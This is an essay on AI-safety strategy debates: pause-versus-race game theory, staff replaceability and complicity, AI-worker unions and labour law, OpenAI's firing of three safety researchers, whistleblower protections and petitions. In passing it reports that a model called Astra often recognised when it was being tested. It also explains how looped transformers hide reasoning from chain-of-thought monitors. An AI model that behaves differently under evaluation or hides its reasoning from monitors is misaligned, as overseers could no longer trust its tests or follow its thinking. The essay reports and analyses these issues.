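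Conditional promises can also be vague. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause. "I think so," he replied, according to a transcript in Shapira (*Special Report*). That condition was almost impossible to meet, so his answer committed the company to nothing. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. That promise doesn't depend on rivals, but only Anthropic can decide when it applies.

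Irving's plan has a similar difficulty at the end, when the company must decide whether enough others have followed. Managers who want to restart could always say that too few have. But by then the company would at least have paused, whereas companies that wait for proof about one another may never stop.

Anthropic's delay to its next model partly resembles what Irving proposes. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety, security and related work by the time of the announcement, and that more than 100 others were following. The company continued its smaller internal research, which will make up some of the lost time. But it has tied the restart to progress on its own safety work, so its rivals can't extend the delay by pausing too.

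### Who can be trusted to win

Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has admired Alexander since his teens. He compares Plan C with a post by an American technology entrepreneur that he finds openly domineering. He says Alexander's plan is much more thoughtful in tone, but that both amount to the same reasoning: powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we must build it before the bad guys do. He says he has only medium confidence in his own argument.

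Buterin's objection relies on Alexander's 2010s essay "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", which distinguishes weapons that work equally well for anyone from those that work better for people who are right. Violence is equally useful to both sides, whereas careful debate favours the side with better evidence. Alexander argued that people who use the first kind of weapon can win only by luck. Buterin applies this to AI companies, arguing that any group that trusts itself can race for a lead, even if it is wrong about its own virtue, and that a Chinese company could justify racing in the same way.

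People's trust in themselves is especially suspect when they benefit from it. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post that divides AI safety work in a similar way, describes people who want status and persuade themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. People with better motives belong to the same social circles and can pick up the belief from them.

Some companies may still be more careful than others, and that difference matters, but Plan C requires a careful company to hold back the most valuable product it has ever made. How a company behaves under smaller temptations is some guide to whether it would do so. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its model Astra even though outside testers had told the company they couldn't determine whether it was safe, partly because the model could often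 recognise when it was being tested.

The first step of Plan C may also make the danger worse. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's race to superintelligence pushes other companies to race too. Anthropic says it needs to be at the frontier to spread good safety practices, but Mowshowitz replies that it could set the same example from second place.

Alexander answered Buterin on X, and Pace (2026) quotes part of the reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander says that he supports bargains that benefit everyone, and that he has repeatedly made a mutual pause that includes governments his first choice. His second choice is a pause agreed among the most careful companies, though he accepts Buterin's point that they might fail to agree. He also offers analogies to supporting the less bad of two companies in a race. Pace thinks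 these analogies are poor and finds Alexander's position deeply distasteful.

This reply makes clear that Alexander isn't recommending a race to the very end. But Buterin's summary already included a pause among the careful companies. Buterin objects mainly to the racing before that pause, and the reply does little to resolve their disagreement about it.

### The pause game

The choice between pausing and racing resembles a simple game in which two companies each decide without knowing what the other will do. In the table, higher numbers mean better results for the company making the choice.

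| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company pauses | 4 | 1 |
| The company races | 5 or 3 | 2 |

If a lone racer gets 5, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better for each company whatever its rival does, because it gets 5 rather than 4 if the rival pauses and 2 rather than 1 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 4 they would get by pausing together.

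If a lone racer gets only 3, the best choice depends on what the rival is likely to do. If the rival pauses with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 50 per cent, and pausing is better above that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Both companies would be willing to pause if each were confident that the other would too.

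More generally, if a lone racer gets *T*, and *T* is below 4, pausing is better when *p* is greater than 1/(5 − *T*). For a *T* of 3.5, the company would need to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would pause. If *T* is 4 or more, racing is never worse than pausing.

The game changes if one company can pause first and let the other see it. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the company races, so racing yields 2, but will follow a pause with probability *q*. Pausing for good is then worth 1 + 3*q*, which exceeds 2 if *q* is more than one-third. This is true even if a lone racer gets 5.

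If the company is willing to resume, pausing can be worthwhile even with a smaller chance that the rival will join. Suppose a short pause that the rival doesn't join leaves the company with 1.8 instead of 1. Pausing is then worth 4*q* + 1.8(1 − *q*), which beats 2 if *q* is above about 9 per cent. The rival also has more reason to join, because if it refuses, it will have the lead alone only briefly before both companies are racing again.

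Nobody in the dispute uses these numbers, so matching each person's view to a game takes some interpretation. Alexander seems to assume two games at once. He expects reckless companies and perhaps China to race whatever anyone else does, as they would if a lone racer got 5. But he thinks the careful companies might agree to pause among themselves, which is much more plausible if a lone racer gets 3. Irving is thinking of the game in which one company moves first and can resume, so he needs only a modest chance that others will follow.

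Buterin objects to how the players arrive at the 5. Each company may value its own victory at 5 because it trusts itself, and its rival's at 1 because it doesn't trust the rival. Both then race, each believing the other left it no choice.

Mowshowitz doubts that racing should be an acceptable option, however much a company might gain from it. Some of the people he defends go further and expect superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it. If they are right, the result is equally terrible whether one company races or both do, so a company loses nothing by pausing. Mowshowitz respects this view but isn't fully convinced by it.

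### What a lone racer would gain

Between American companies, the reward for racing alone looks closer to 5. 80,000 Hours points out that each week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win its customers, investors and best researchers. In 2025 OpenAI added a statement to its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

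Between countries, it may be closer to 3, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by following American ones. They train models on the outputs of American models (distillation), copy methods that others have already tested, and sometimes obtain secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer new ideas and models to copy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that American limits would slow China.

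ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing AI development. If American companies only delayed releasing finished models, Chinese companies would also wait longer to learn from them, so the true gap between them would probably remain and might grow. Limits on computing power or on using AI to automate research would use up a good part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Each advance needs several times more computing power than the last, so losing a large share of that power would set companies back less than one might expect.

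These estimates apply to a slowdown, and a complete halt would still give up the lead eventually. Lifland nevertheless wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. He would have it resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. This is close to Irving's plan, but applies to a country rather than a company.

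### Whether somebody else would do the work

An employee has less control over the race than a company does. Her effect depends partly on her replaceability, which is how much of the same work someone else would do if she left. The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how capability and safety researchers differ in this respect. Each point stands for the same small amount of catastrophic risk per year, and a minus sign means that the risk falls.

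| | Capability researcher | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of her work | +10 | −10 |
| Effect of her replacement's work | +9 | −7 |
| Change when the replacement takes over | −1 | +3 |
| Loss of her cautious influence on colleagues | +2 | +2 |
| Total change if she leaves quietly | +1 | +5 |

The capability researcher's work adds ten points of risk, but her departure removes only one, because her replacement is nearly as good. The company also loses somebody who urged caution in meetings, so leaving quietly raises the risk slightly overall. The safety researcher is harder to replace, since fewer people have both her skills and her worries, so her departure does more harm.

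Either researcher could still do more good by leaving if her later work reduced the risk enough to make up for her departure. The capability researcher would need to cut it by more than one point, and the safety researcher by more than five, through public warnings, government work or research elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo probably did more good by leaving OpenAI, because he changed its exit terms and became a prominent forecaster. Someone who leaves for a similar job at a rival probably would not.

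The figures change when many people leave together, because the company runs out of good replacements. Suppose each new capability researcher then adds only 5 points of risk, and each new safety researcher removes only 2. A capability researcher's departure would cut the risk by 3 points in total, while a safety researcher's would raise it by 10. SURA, as Alexander defines it, calls for both groups to leave en masse, although in this example that is a good idea for capability staff and a terrible one for safety staff.

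The example probably overstates how replaceable capability researchers are. If Anthropic fills a vacancy by hiring from Google, Google then has a vacancy, and so on until some company hires a weaker candidate or leaves the job unfilled. If the researcher leaves the industry for good, frontier AI as a whole may lose more than her employer does.

It may also overstate the good that safety researchers do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly from alignment research. It also made chatbots far more useful, which helped start the commercial race. If a safety researcher's work adds as much risk as it removes, and her replacement's would too, she loses only the two points of influence on her colleagues by leaving.

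### Complicity

Some people reject this sort of calculation. In June 2026, Holly Elmore, the executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, told the podcaster Liron Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." She objects to safety staff as well as to those who make models more capable. Respected people who stay can make the company look responsible, even if their own work is harmless.

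The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of this conflict in 1973. George, a chemist with a family to support, is offered a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He hates such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will pursue the research more eagerly. On a simple calculation of the consequences, George should accept. Williams objected that this reasoning treats George's deepest convictions as just one more item to add up, and that it overlooks the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves.

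The capability researcher in the table is in a similar position. Her work adds ten points of risk if she stays, and somebody else's adds nine if she leaves. On Williams's view, she can reasonably care about whose work it is, even though leaving reduces the risk by only one point. Robert O'Callahan left Google for this kind of reason.

A serious objection is that if leaving makes a catastrophe more likely, she protects her conscience while putting other people at greater risk, and they might well prefer her to stay. But a rule that people should stay in such cases would excuse too much, because almost anyone doing harmful work can point to a worse person who would do it instead. If everyone accepted that excuse, no dangerous project would run short of staff. Mowshowitz says he isn't a deontologist (someone who thinks some acts are wrong whatever their results), but he still finds something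 close to evil in building a thing that might kill everyone.

Complicity also comes in degrees. A researcher who designs a more powerful model is more responsible for it than one who tests it for dangerous abilities, and much more responsible than a cook at the company. Paying for a subscription or buying Anthropic's shares also helps the company a little. The argument from complicity is therefore most convincing for capability researchers. It applies to safety researchers only if their work, or the reputation they lend the company, mainly helps it to race.

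### Staying but refusing capability work

Some employees could stay but refuse to do capability work, avoiding both complicity in that work and the losses caused by leaving. The capability researcher might tell her manager that she will no longer help to make models more powerful, and ask to move to a safety team. Using the table's figures, her replacement would still add nine points of risk instead of her ten, but the company would keep her cautious influence. If her new work removed another four points, the risk would fall by five, whereas leaving quietly would raise it by one.

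This works only if the company lets her move. Anthropic's transfers show that a company can find safety work for capability engineers when it wants to, but a manager may be less willing to move one person during a product launch. He could dismiss her, though that might embarrass the company and upset her colleagues, or he could give her a post with no influence and wait for a better excuse to dismiss her. If he sidelined her, she would lose most of her usefulness inside the company without gaining the public attention of a resignation.

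Outsiders can easily check whether someone has resigned, but not whether someone who stayed is refusing the right tasks, and she may not be sure herself. Tests that reveal a model's weaknesses help engineers to improve it, and a better way of supervising AI agents can make it profitable to deploy more of them. Her salary, shares and friendships give her reasons to classify a doubtful task as safety work.

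As a precaution, a worried employee can write down which tasks she will refuse and what would make her leave, and give the list to a friend outside the industry. The friend won't be able to judge every technical detail, but can ask her in six months whether she has kept to it.

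## Unions, strikes and whistleblowing at AI companies

An employee who refuses alone to work on AI capabilities depends on her manager's goodwill. If she and her colleagues refuse together, US law may protect them from punishment, and the company has more to lose by punishing them. In autumn 2026, some AI staff began to ask what a union, or something like one, could do about the danger of frontier AI.

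### The coalition and Alexander's proposal

Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Jacob Coxon resigned. It was one of several groups that AI researchers had created to win lasting safeguards. The Irish Times reported that it began as a side project. In November, Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that it was already supporting interested employees and looking into other ways to organise. Neither account mentions a concession it has won from a company, though the group is young and much of this work happens in private.

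Alexander, who opposes SURA, proposes that employees who stay organise like a union without seeking official recognition. They could call themselves a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. The group could demand that a company admit independent evaluators by a fixed date, disclose how it divides its computing power, or follow a fair process before dismissing anyone. It might even help executives whom the staff trust by making their promises more believable. Nobody inside a company can currently enforce its promises, but organised staff could threaten to protest if managers broke one.

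Alexander doesn't expect AI staff to form an official majority union. Such a union would oblige the company to bargain in good faith, though not to agree to anything. He writes that forming one takes the support of a majority of workers in a secret ballot, but US law requires only a majority of those who vote.

### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covers most private employers in the United States. Section 7 gives employees the right to form unions and to act together over pay or working conditions, which the law calls "concerted activity". Employers may not punish them for doing so, whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that a company had broken the law by firing seven workers without a union who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop.

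Alexander is therefore roughly right that two employees behind a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would count as a labour organisation. But their group must exist at least partly to deal with the employer over matters such as grievances, pay or conditions, so a group that only discussed extinction would not qualify. The Act also bars employers from running or funding a labour organisation, even if executives support its aims.

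The Act excludes supervisors, meaning anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, promote, discipline or assign work to other employees, or who can effectively recommend such decisions. A research lead may fit this description even if she spends most of her day writing code. The Supreme Court also excludes managerial employees, who help to set company policy. Alexander doesn't mention either exclusion, but they mean that the senior researchers a company would least like to lose are the most likely to have no protection.

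It is even harder to say whether the law protects political demands. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), a paper company had stopped its employees from handing out a union newsletter at the plant. The newsletter urged them to oppose an anti-union clause in the Texas constitution and criticised the president for vetoing a higher minimum wage. The Supreme Court sided with the employees, holding that workers may seek better conditions through politics as well as from their employer directly. It added that some causes are too weakly linked to employees' interests as employees for the National Labor Relations Act to cover them.

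Alexander argues that researchers' fear of recursive self-improvement is naturally a workplace issue, because recursive self-improvement would automate their jobs. This is a good argument under *Eastex*, and it might attract colleagues who don't fear extinction. He doubts that staff could just argue that the end of the world would worsen their working conditions, because he says a general disaster counts legally only if it would harm those conditions more than everything else. The Court did not state this test in *Eastex*, but its reasoning supports a similar limit.

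The table applies these rules to some possible demands. The last column is an estimate because no court is known to have ruled on such demands from AI staff.

| Demand | Link to the employees' own jobs | Likely protection |
|---|---|---|
| A fair hearing before dismissal | Direct | Strong |
| Clear rules on talking to outside evaluators | Direct, because staff can lose their jobs over it | Strong |
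| Consultation before AI takes over research jobs | Direct | Strong |
| More people on the safety team | Partly about workload | Arguable |
| A halt to training a dangerous model | Mostly about the public | Weak |

Even strong legal protection works slowly. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the National Labor Relations Act, can order a company to reinstate a worker and make up lost pay, but it can't fine the company. A contested case can last for years, which may be too slow for a worker who expects AGI in three years.

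### Which strikes keep their protection

The Act normally protects workers who strike over their working conditions, but they lose that protection if they occupy the building, break a no-strike promise in a union contract, or repeatedly stop and restart work as a tactic. They generally also lose it if they refuse part of the job while still drawing their salaries.

The rule against partial strikes makes it risky for AI staff to refuse only some of their work. Some Google DeepMind employees have considered "research strikes", in which they would withhold work likely to bring significant improvements to products such as the Gemini assistant, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. In the United States a company could probably discipline people for this, and for one of Alexander's own examples, in which OpenAI's researchers jointly refuse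 to build a particular kind of model. To be safer legally, the researchers would have to stop all their work, including any that makes the models less dangerous.

A company can't fire people for taking part in a protected strike, but it may hire permanent replacements if the strike is over pay or conditions. Replaced strikers who offer unconditionally to return remain employees, and the company must offer them suitable vacancies as they arise. Alexander is therefore slightly wrong to say the company could fire them because their jobs were filled. If the company's own violation of labour law caused the strike, it must take the strikers back as soon as they offer unconditionally to return, even if that means dismissing the replacements.

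Congress also provided in 1947 that people who stop work in good faith because of abnormally dangerous conditions are not on strike. The rule covers dangers at the workplace, such as gas in a mine, and the Supreme Court has since required objective evidence of them. It almost certainly does not cover employees who stop work because a model might escape next year and harm people elsewhere.

Alexander admits that staff who strike over a pure safety issue can lose their legal protection against being fired, but he thinks the scarcity of good researchers matters more than the law. He estimates that they are worth tens of millions of dollars each, and he thinks firing dozens of them at once would be a public relations disaster. If he is right, the gaps in the law are tolerable for a famous researcher but more worrying for a junior engineer, or for a foreign employee on an H-1B visa, who generally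 has 60 days to find another sponsor after losing her job.

### Deals between the staff of rival companies

When staff at only one company organise, rival companies can carry on, just as they can when one company acts alone. Alexander suggests that staff groups at different companies could make agreements, since antitrust law restricts unions less than companies. His example concerns the looped transformer, a model that passes information through some of its layers more than once before producing each piece of text. Such a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out, which makes it harder to monitor.

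Suppose Sam Altman tells his researchers that OpenAI must build one before Anthropic does. The researchers call their friends at Anthropic, who promise to strike if their own company builds one. Neither company then needs to fear that the other will build one first, and Alexander hopes such a deal could become an industry standard or even the start of an international pause.

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Union members agree not to undercut one another's wages, which could violate the Act, so Congress wrote an exemption for unions into later laws. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held that the exemption applies as long as a union acts in its own interest and does not combine with groups outside the labour movement.

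Unions have lost their antitrust exemption before by combining with outside groups. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), an electricians' union in New York joined local manufacturers and contractors to keep other firms' equipment out of the city. The Supreme Court said the union could have pursued its aims alone, but lost its exemption by helping businesses control the market. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court held that a union has no exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose wage terms on their competitors.

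Alexander's deal has two weaknesses under these cases. First, its main purpose is to stop two companies from making a product, and a court could decide that this has too little to do with the employees' pay or conditions. Second, if executives encourage the deal, the staff are relaying an agreement between competitors. Alexander concedes that his example may be borderline legal, depending on how much it looked like "a nod-and-wink deal" between the two chief executives.

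He would still welcome borderline cases, because AGI might arrive before a lawsuit ends and he expects any sanctions to be weak. That seems too relaxed about the legal risk. Breaking the Sherman Act is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for three times their losses. Prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for schemes such as price-fixing, so prison is unlikely, but a large damages claim could ruin a small staff organisation.

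Courts would find it harder to order the staff back to work. In 1980 American dockworkers refused to handle cargo going to or from the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. The Supreme Court ruled in *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1982) that the federal law limiting injunctions in labour disputes covered this stoppage even though its motive was political. In another case that year, however, the Court held that the same boycott had unlawfully targeted businesses outside the dispute and that an importer could sue.

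Staff who want to influence several companies have less risky options. Staff at each company can press their own employer for the same thing without promising anything to staff elsewhere. They can also jointly ask the government for a pause, because antitrust law does not punish people for petitioning the government together.

### The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind's London office have come closest to forming a conventional union, mainly because of military contracts. In early May 2026 two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of at least 1,000 staff. The organisers wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. They also wanted the company to restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral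 grounds.

At DeepMind, 98 per cent of CWU members backed a request for union recognition, but employees generally did not vote on it (Fortune, 2026). Many headlines wrongly announced that DeepMind's staff had voted to unionise. One employee told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that managers had ignored earlier petitions with hundreds of signatures and answered questions at staff meetings with lines from the communications team.

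Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to trigger a binding ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that WIRED saw the application. The CWU's John Chadfield complained that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

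As of 1 December the vote had not happened. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, says there are 1,200 staff and expects the vote soon. The unions need more votes for than against, and the organisers hope over half the office will vote.

Winning union recognition might not give DeepMind staff what they want most, a say over which contracts they work on. Britain's compulsory recognition procedure covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. Business strategy is understood to be outside it, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*, and Google now argues that staff cannot use it to negotiate over contracts. The union could still raise military work informally, and Google might prefer discussing it to having a public row. British law also protects strikes only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment,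 and only after a proper ballot. A strike for a contractual right to refuse certain work would therefore have a stronger claim to legal protection than a strike in protest against the Israeli army.

The campaign may already have had some effect. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who took part in it, resigned publicly over the lack of human oversight in military uses of AI. Google is now looking to amend the lifelong non-disparagement clauses that she exposed. Steinhorn's sources think the bad publicity has also made managers more cautious with the organisers.

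Another union, Prospect, won a smaller concession at Google in November, a deal that lets it speak to the company's employees across the UK (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). The deal came days after new rules gave unions greater access to workplaces (Law360, *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*), so the rules were probably a large part of why Google agreed.

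Unions remain rare in American technology companies. Andrias writes in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that only 1.3 per cent of workers in professional and technical services belong to one. High pay and sympathy with management are the usual explanations. She adds that many technology workers chose their careers to benefit society, and can feel betrayed enough to organise when their employer seems to be harming it.

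More ordinary grievances may recruit people faster. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against a programme that records their computer use to train AI. Such monitoring is plainly a working condition, so American staff have strong legal protection when they organise against it. An organisation that began this way might later take up safety, though members who joined to stop the monitoring might not want it to.

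### How long the leverage will last

The economic case for organising now is that AI companies depend on a few thousand people whom they are trying to replace with software. Lovely writes in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that if the companies succeed, the researchers' bargaining power "goes away first", before everybody else's. Alexander thinks this could start as soon as 2027. Organisers at DeepMind make the same argument to their colleagues.

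The companies' own figures suggest that automation of AI research is advancing quickly. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. No outsider has confirmed either company's measurements.

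These numbers don't directly measure bargaining power. While AI still needs supervision, each remaining researcher may oversee more of it, so a walkout could do the company more harm than before. Researchers' power would then grow until the company no longer needed them, and collapse fairly suddenly. Staff who waited for a clear sign that their power was declining would probably act too late.

It is also uncertain how hard researchers are to replace today. Employees whom Steinhorn interviewed say that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years and that its managers worry a great deal about people leaving, but these employees are organisers and have a reason to stress their own value. Meta cut around 10 per cent of its workforce in May, though few of those people can have been frontier researchers. Coxon's departure did not visibly delay Anthropic's work, and OpenAI was willing to lose three prominent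 safety researchers in one day. Such companies might still be unable to manage without a hundred people. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023 and the threat succeeded, but no group worried about safety has yet gathered comparable numbers.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Balesni and Korbak had led an influential paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. They feared that new model designs such as looped transformers would make this reasoning less informative. In August 2026 Balesni and some colleagues wrote a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide this reasoning. He discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

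On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. A week later the company summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted in the *Hindustan Times*.

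OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed three safety researchers and said they had mishandled sensitive information. After the three published a letter disputing this, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not say what the breach was. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said the company had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

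Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* sets out the different reasons the researchers say OpenAI gave them. By their account, OpenAI told Korbak that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack, although talking to METR was his job. It told Balesni that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. It told Wang only that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes.

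Signal was not an approved channel, and disappearing messages would have made it harder for the company to rule out a leak. But Balesni says he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help with its investigation. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email itself, so it is unclear what Wang had done wrong.

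Nobody has shown publicly that any of the three leaked company secrets, which they and Greenblatt all deny, or that OpenAI fired them for their views on safety. Alexander writes that the accusations "now seem to be false" and that OpenAI most likely wanted to make an example of somebody near the leak. This may be right, but it goes further than the public evidence. OpenAI could also have found a real breach of its rules and been quicker to punish it because the three were troublesome.

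The dismissals may discourage others, whatever the motive. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns.

In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls those rules a key early test of whether the company still welcomes dissent. One of the researchers' fears has not come true so far, because OpenAI named METR among its embedded assessors in November.

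A union might have forced OpenAI to justify the three dismissals to an arbitrator, since most American union contracts require a good reason for dismissal. Without such a contract, most US employers can fire people for any reason the law does not forbid. The three employees could argue that they had engaged in legally protected concerted activity, but they were campaigning about the design of AI models, which is only loosely connected to their own working conditions.

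### What whistleblowers can and cannot rely on

Whistleblower laws protect individuals as well as groups, but many cover only reports of illegal conduct, and building a dangerous AI system may be legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tried to address this gap with an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, The Spokesman-Review reported. Some signed anonymously because they feared repercussions, according to *Ex-OpenAI staff call for “right to warn” about AI risks without retaliation*.

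The signatories asked companies for four things:

- an end to agreements that stop people from criticising a company over risks
- an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- a culture that allows open criticism, provided staff protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who share confidential information about risks publicly after other channels have failed

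The last request went further than most laws, but it was not binding. Some of Google DeepMind's staff were still demanding a right to warn in November 2026, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these ideas law. It protects employees at frontier developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority to deal with the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's transparency rules or that it poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,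 or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

These provisions don't cover an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety, although California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports a suspected crime or other violation. Neither law gives her a general right to go to a journalist. If OpenAI's three researchers had been working in California, SB 53 might have covered their warnings to managers, but probably not their conversations with Greenblatt.

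The European Union's AI Office opened a confidential channel in November 2025 for reporting breaches of the AI Act, and people can use it anonymously. The EU's whistleblower directive, which forbids retaliation, was due to cover such reports from August 2026. It also protects contractors and former staff, and allows public disclosure in limited cases, such as an imminent danger. But the report must concern a breach of EU law, and an employee in San Francisco might struggle to enforce European protection against an American employer.

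The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would protect employees and contractors at AI companies who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company has broken no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, but Congress is not known to have passed it.

| Measure | Whom it protects | Whom they may tell | What it leaves exposed |
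|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Warn | Current and former staff, if companies agree | Boards, regulators, independent experts and, as a last resort, the public | Everyone, unless a company adopts it |
| SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | State and federal authorities, and certain people in the company | Most other staff, and disclosures to the press |
| EU channel and directive | Workers, contractors and former staff | The AI Office and, in limited cases, the public | Reports of lawful dangers, and perhaps staff outside Europe |
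| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | Federal authorities, Congress and managers | Everyone, until it becomes law |

Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares in November. Federal law forbids listed companies from retaliating against employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders. This could help someone who believed that the company had misled investors about its safety work, but not someone who thought the plans it had honestly disclosed were reckless.

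These laws mostly help people after a company has retaliated, so it matters whether the company can identify them. Alexander says organisers recommend contacting Psst, a nonprofit that gives legal advice to technology workers, before doing anything else. They warn that companies check how often each employee opened a leaked document, because someone agonising over whether to leak it tends to reread it. Complaining internally first can also reveal who the whistleblower is, yet telling a manager is often the decent thing to do, and the manager may well fix the problem. US law lets an employee disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so she can get advice before she tells her manager.

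## Petitions asking governments to slow AI

Someone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast, but has nothing to report as a whistleblower, can sign a petition. Signing usually takes a minute and doesn't require a lawyer. The table compares four well-known petitions about advanced AI.

| Petition | Request | Addressed to | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, March 2023 | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | AI labs, and governments if the labs refused | Over 30,000 people, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk |
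| *Statement on AI Risk*, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Nobody in particular | Hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe and the public strongly supports it | Nobody by name, though only governments could enforce it | Over 100,000 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry |
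| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development | The US government | Over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies |

### Three earlier petitions

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. No leading company appears to have paused. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5, but he didn't present this as a concession and complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

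In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act responded by calling for a world summit on AI. They said they shared some of the letter's concerns but found parts of it alarmist.

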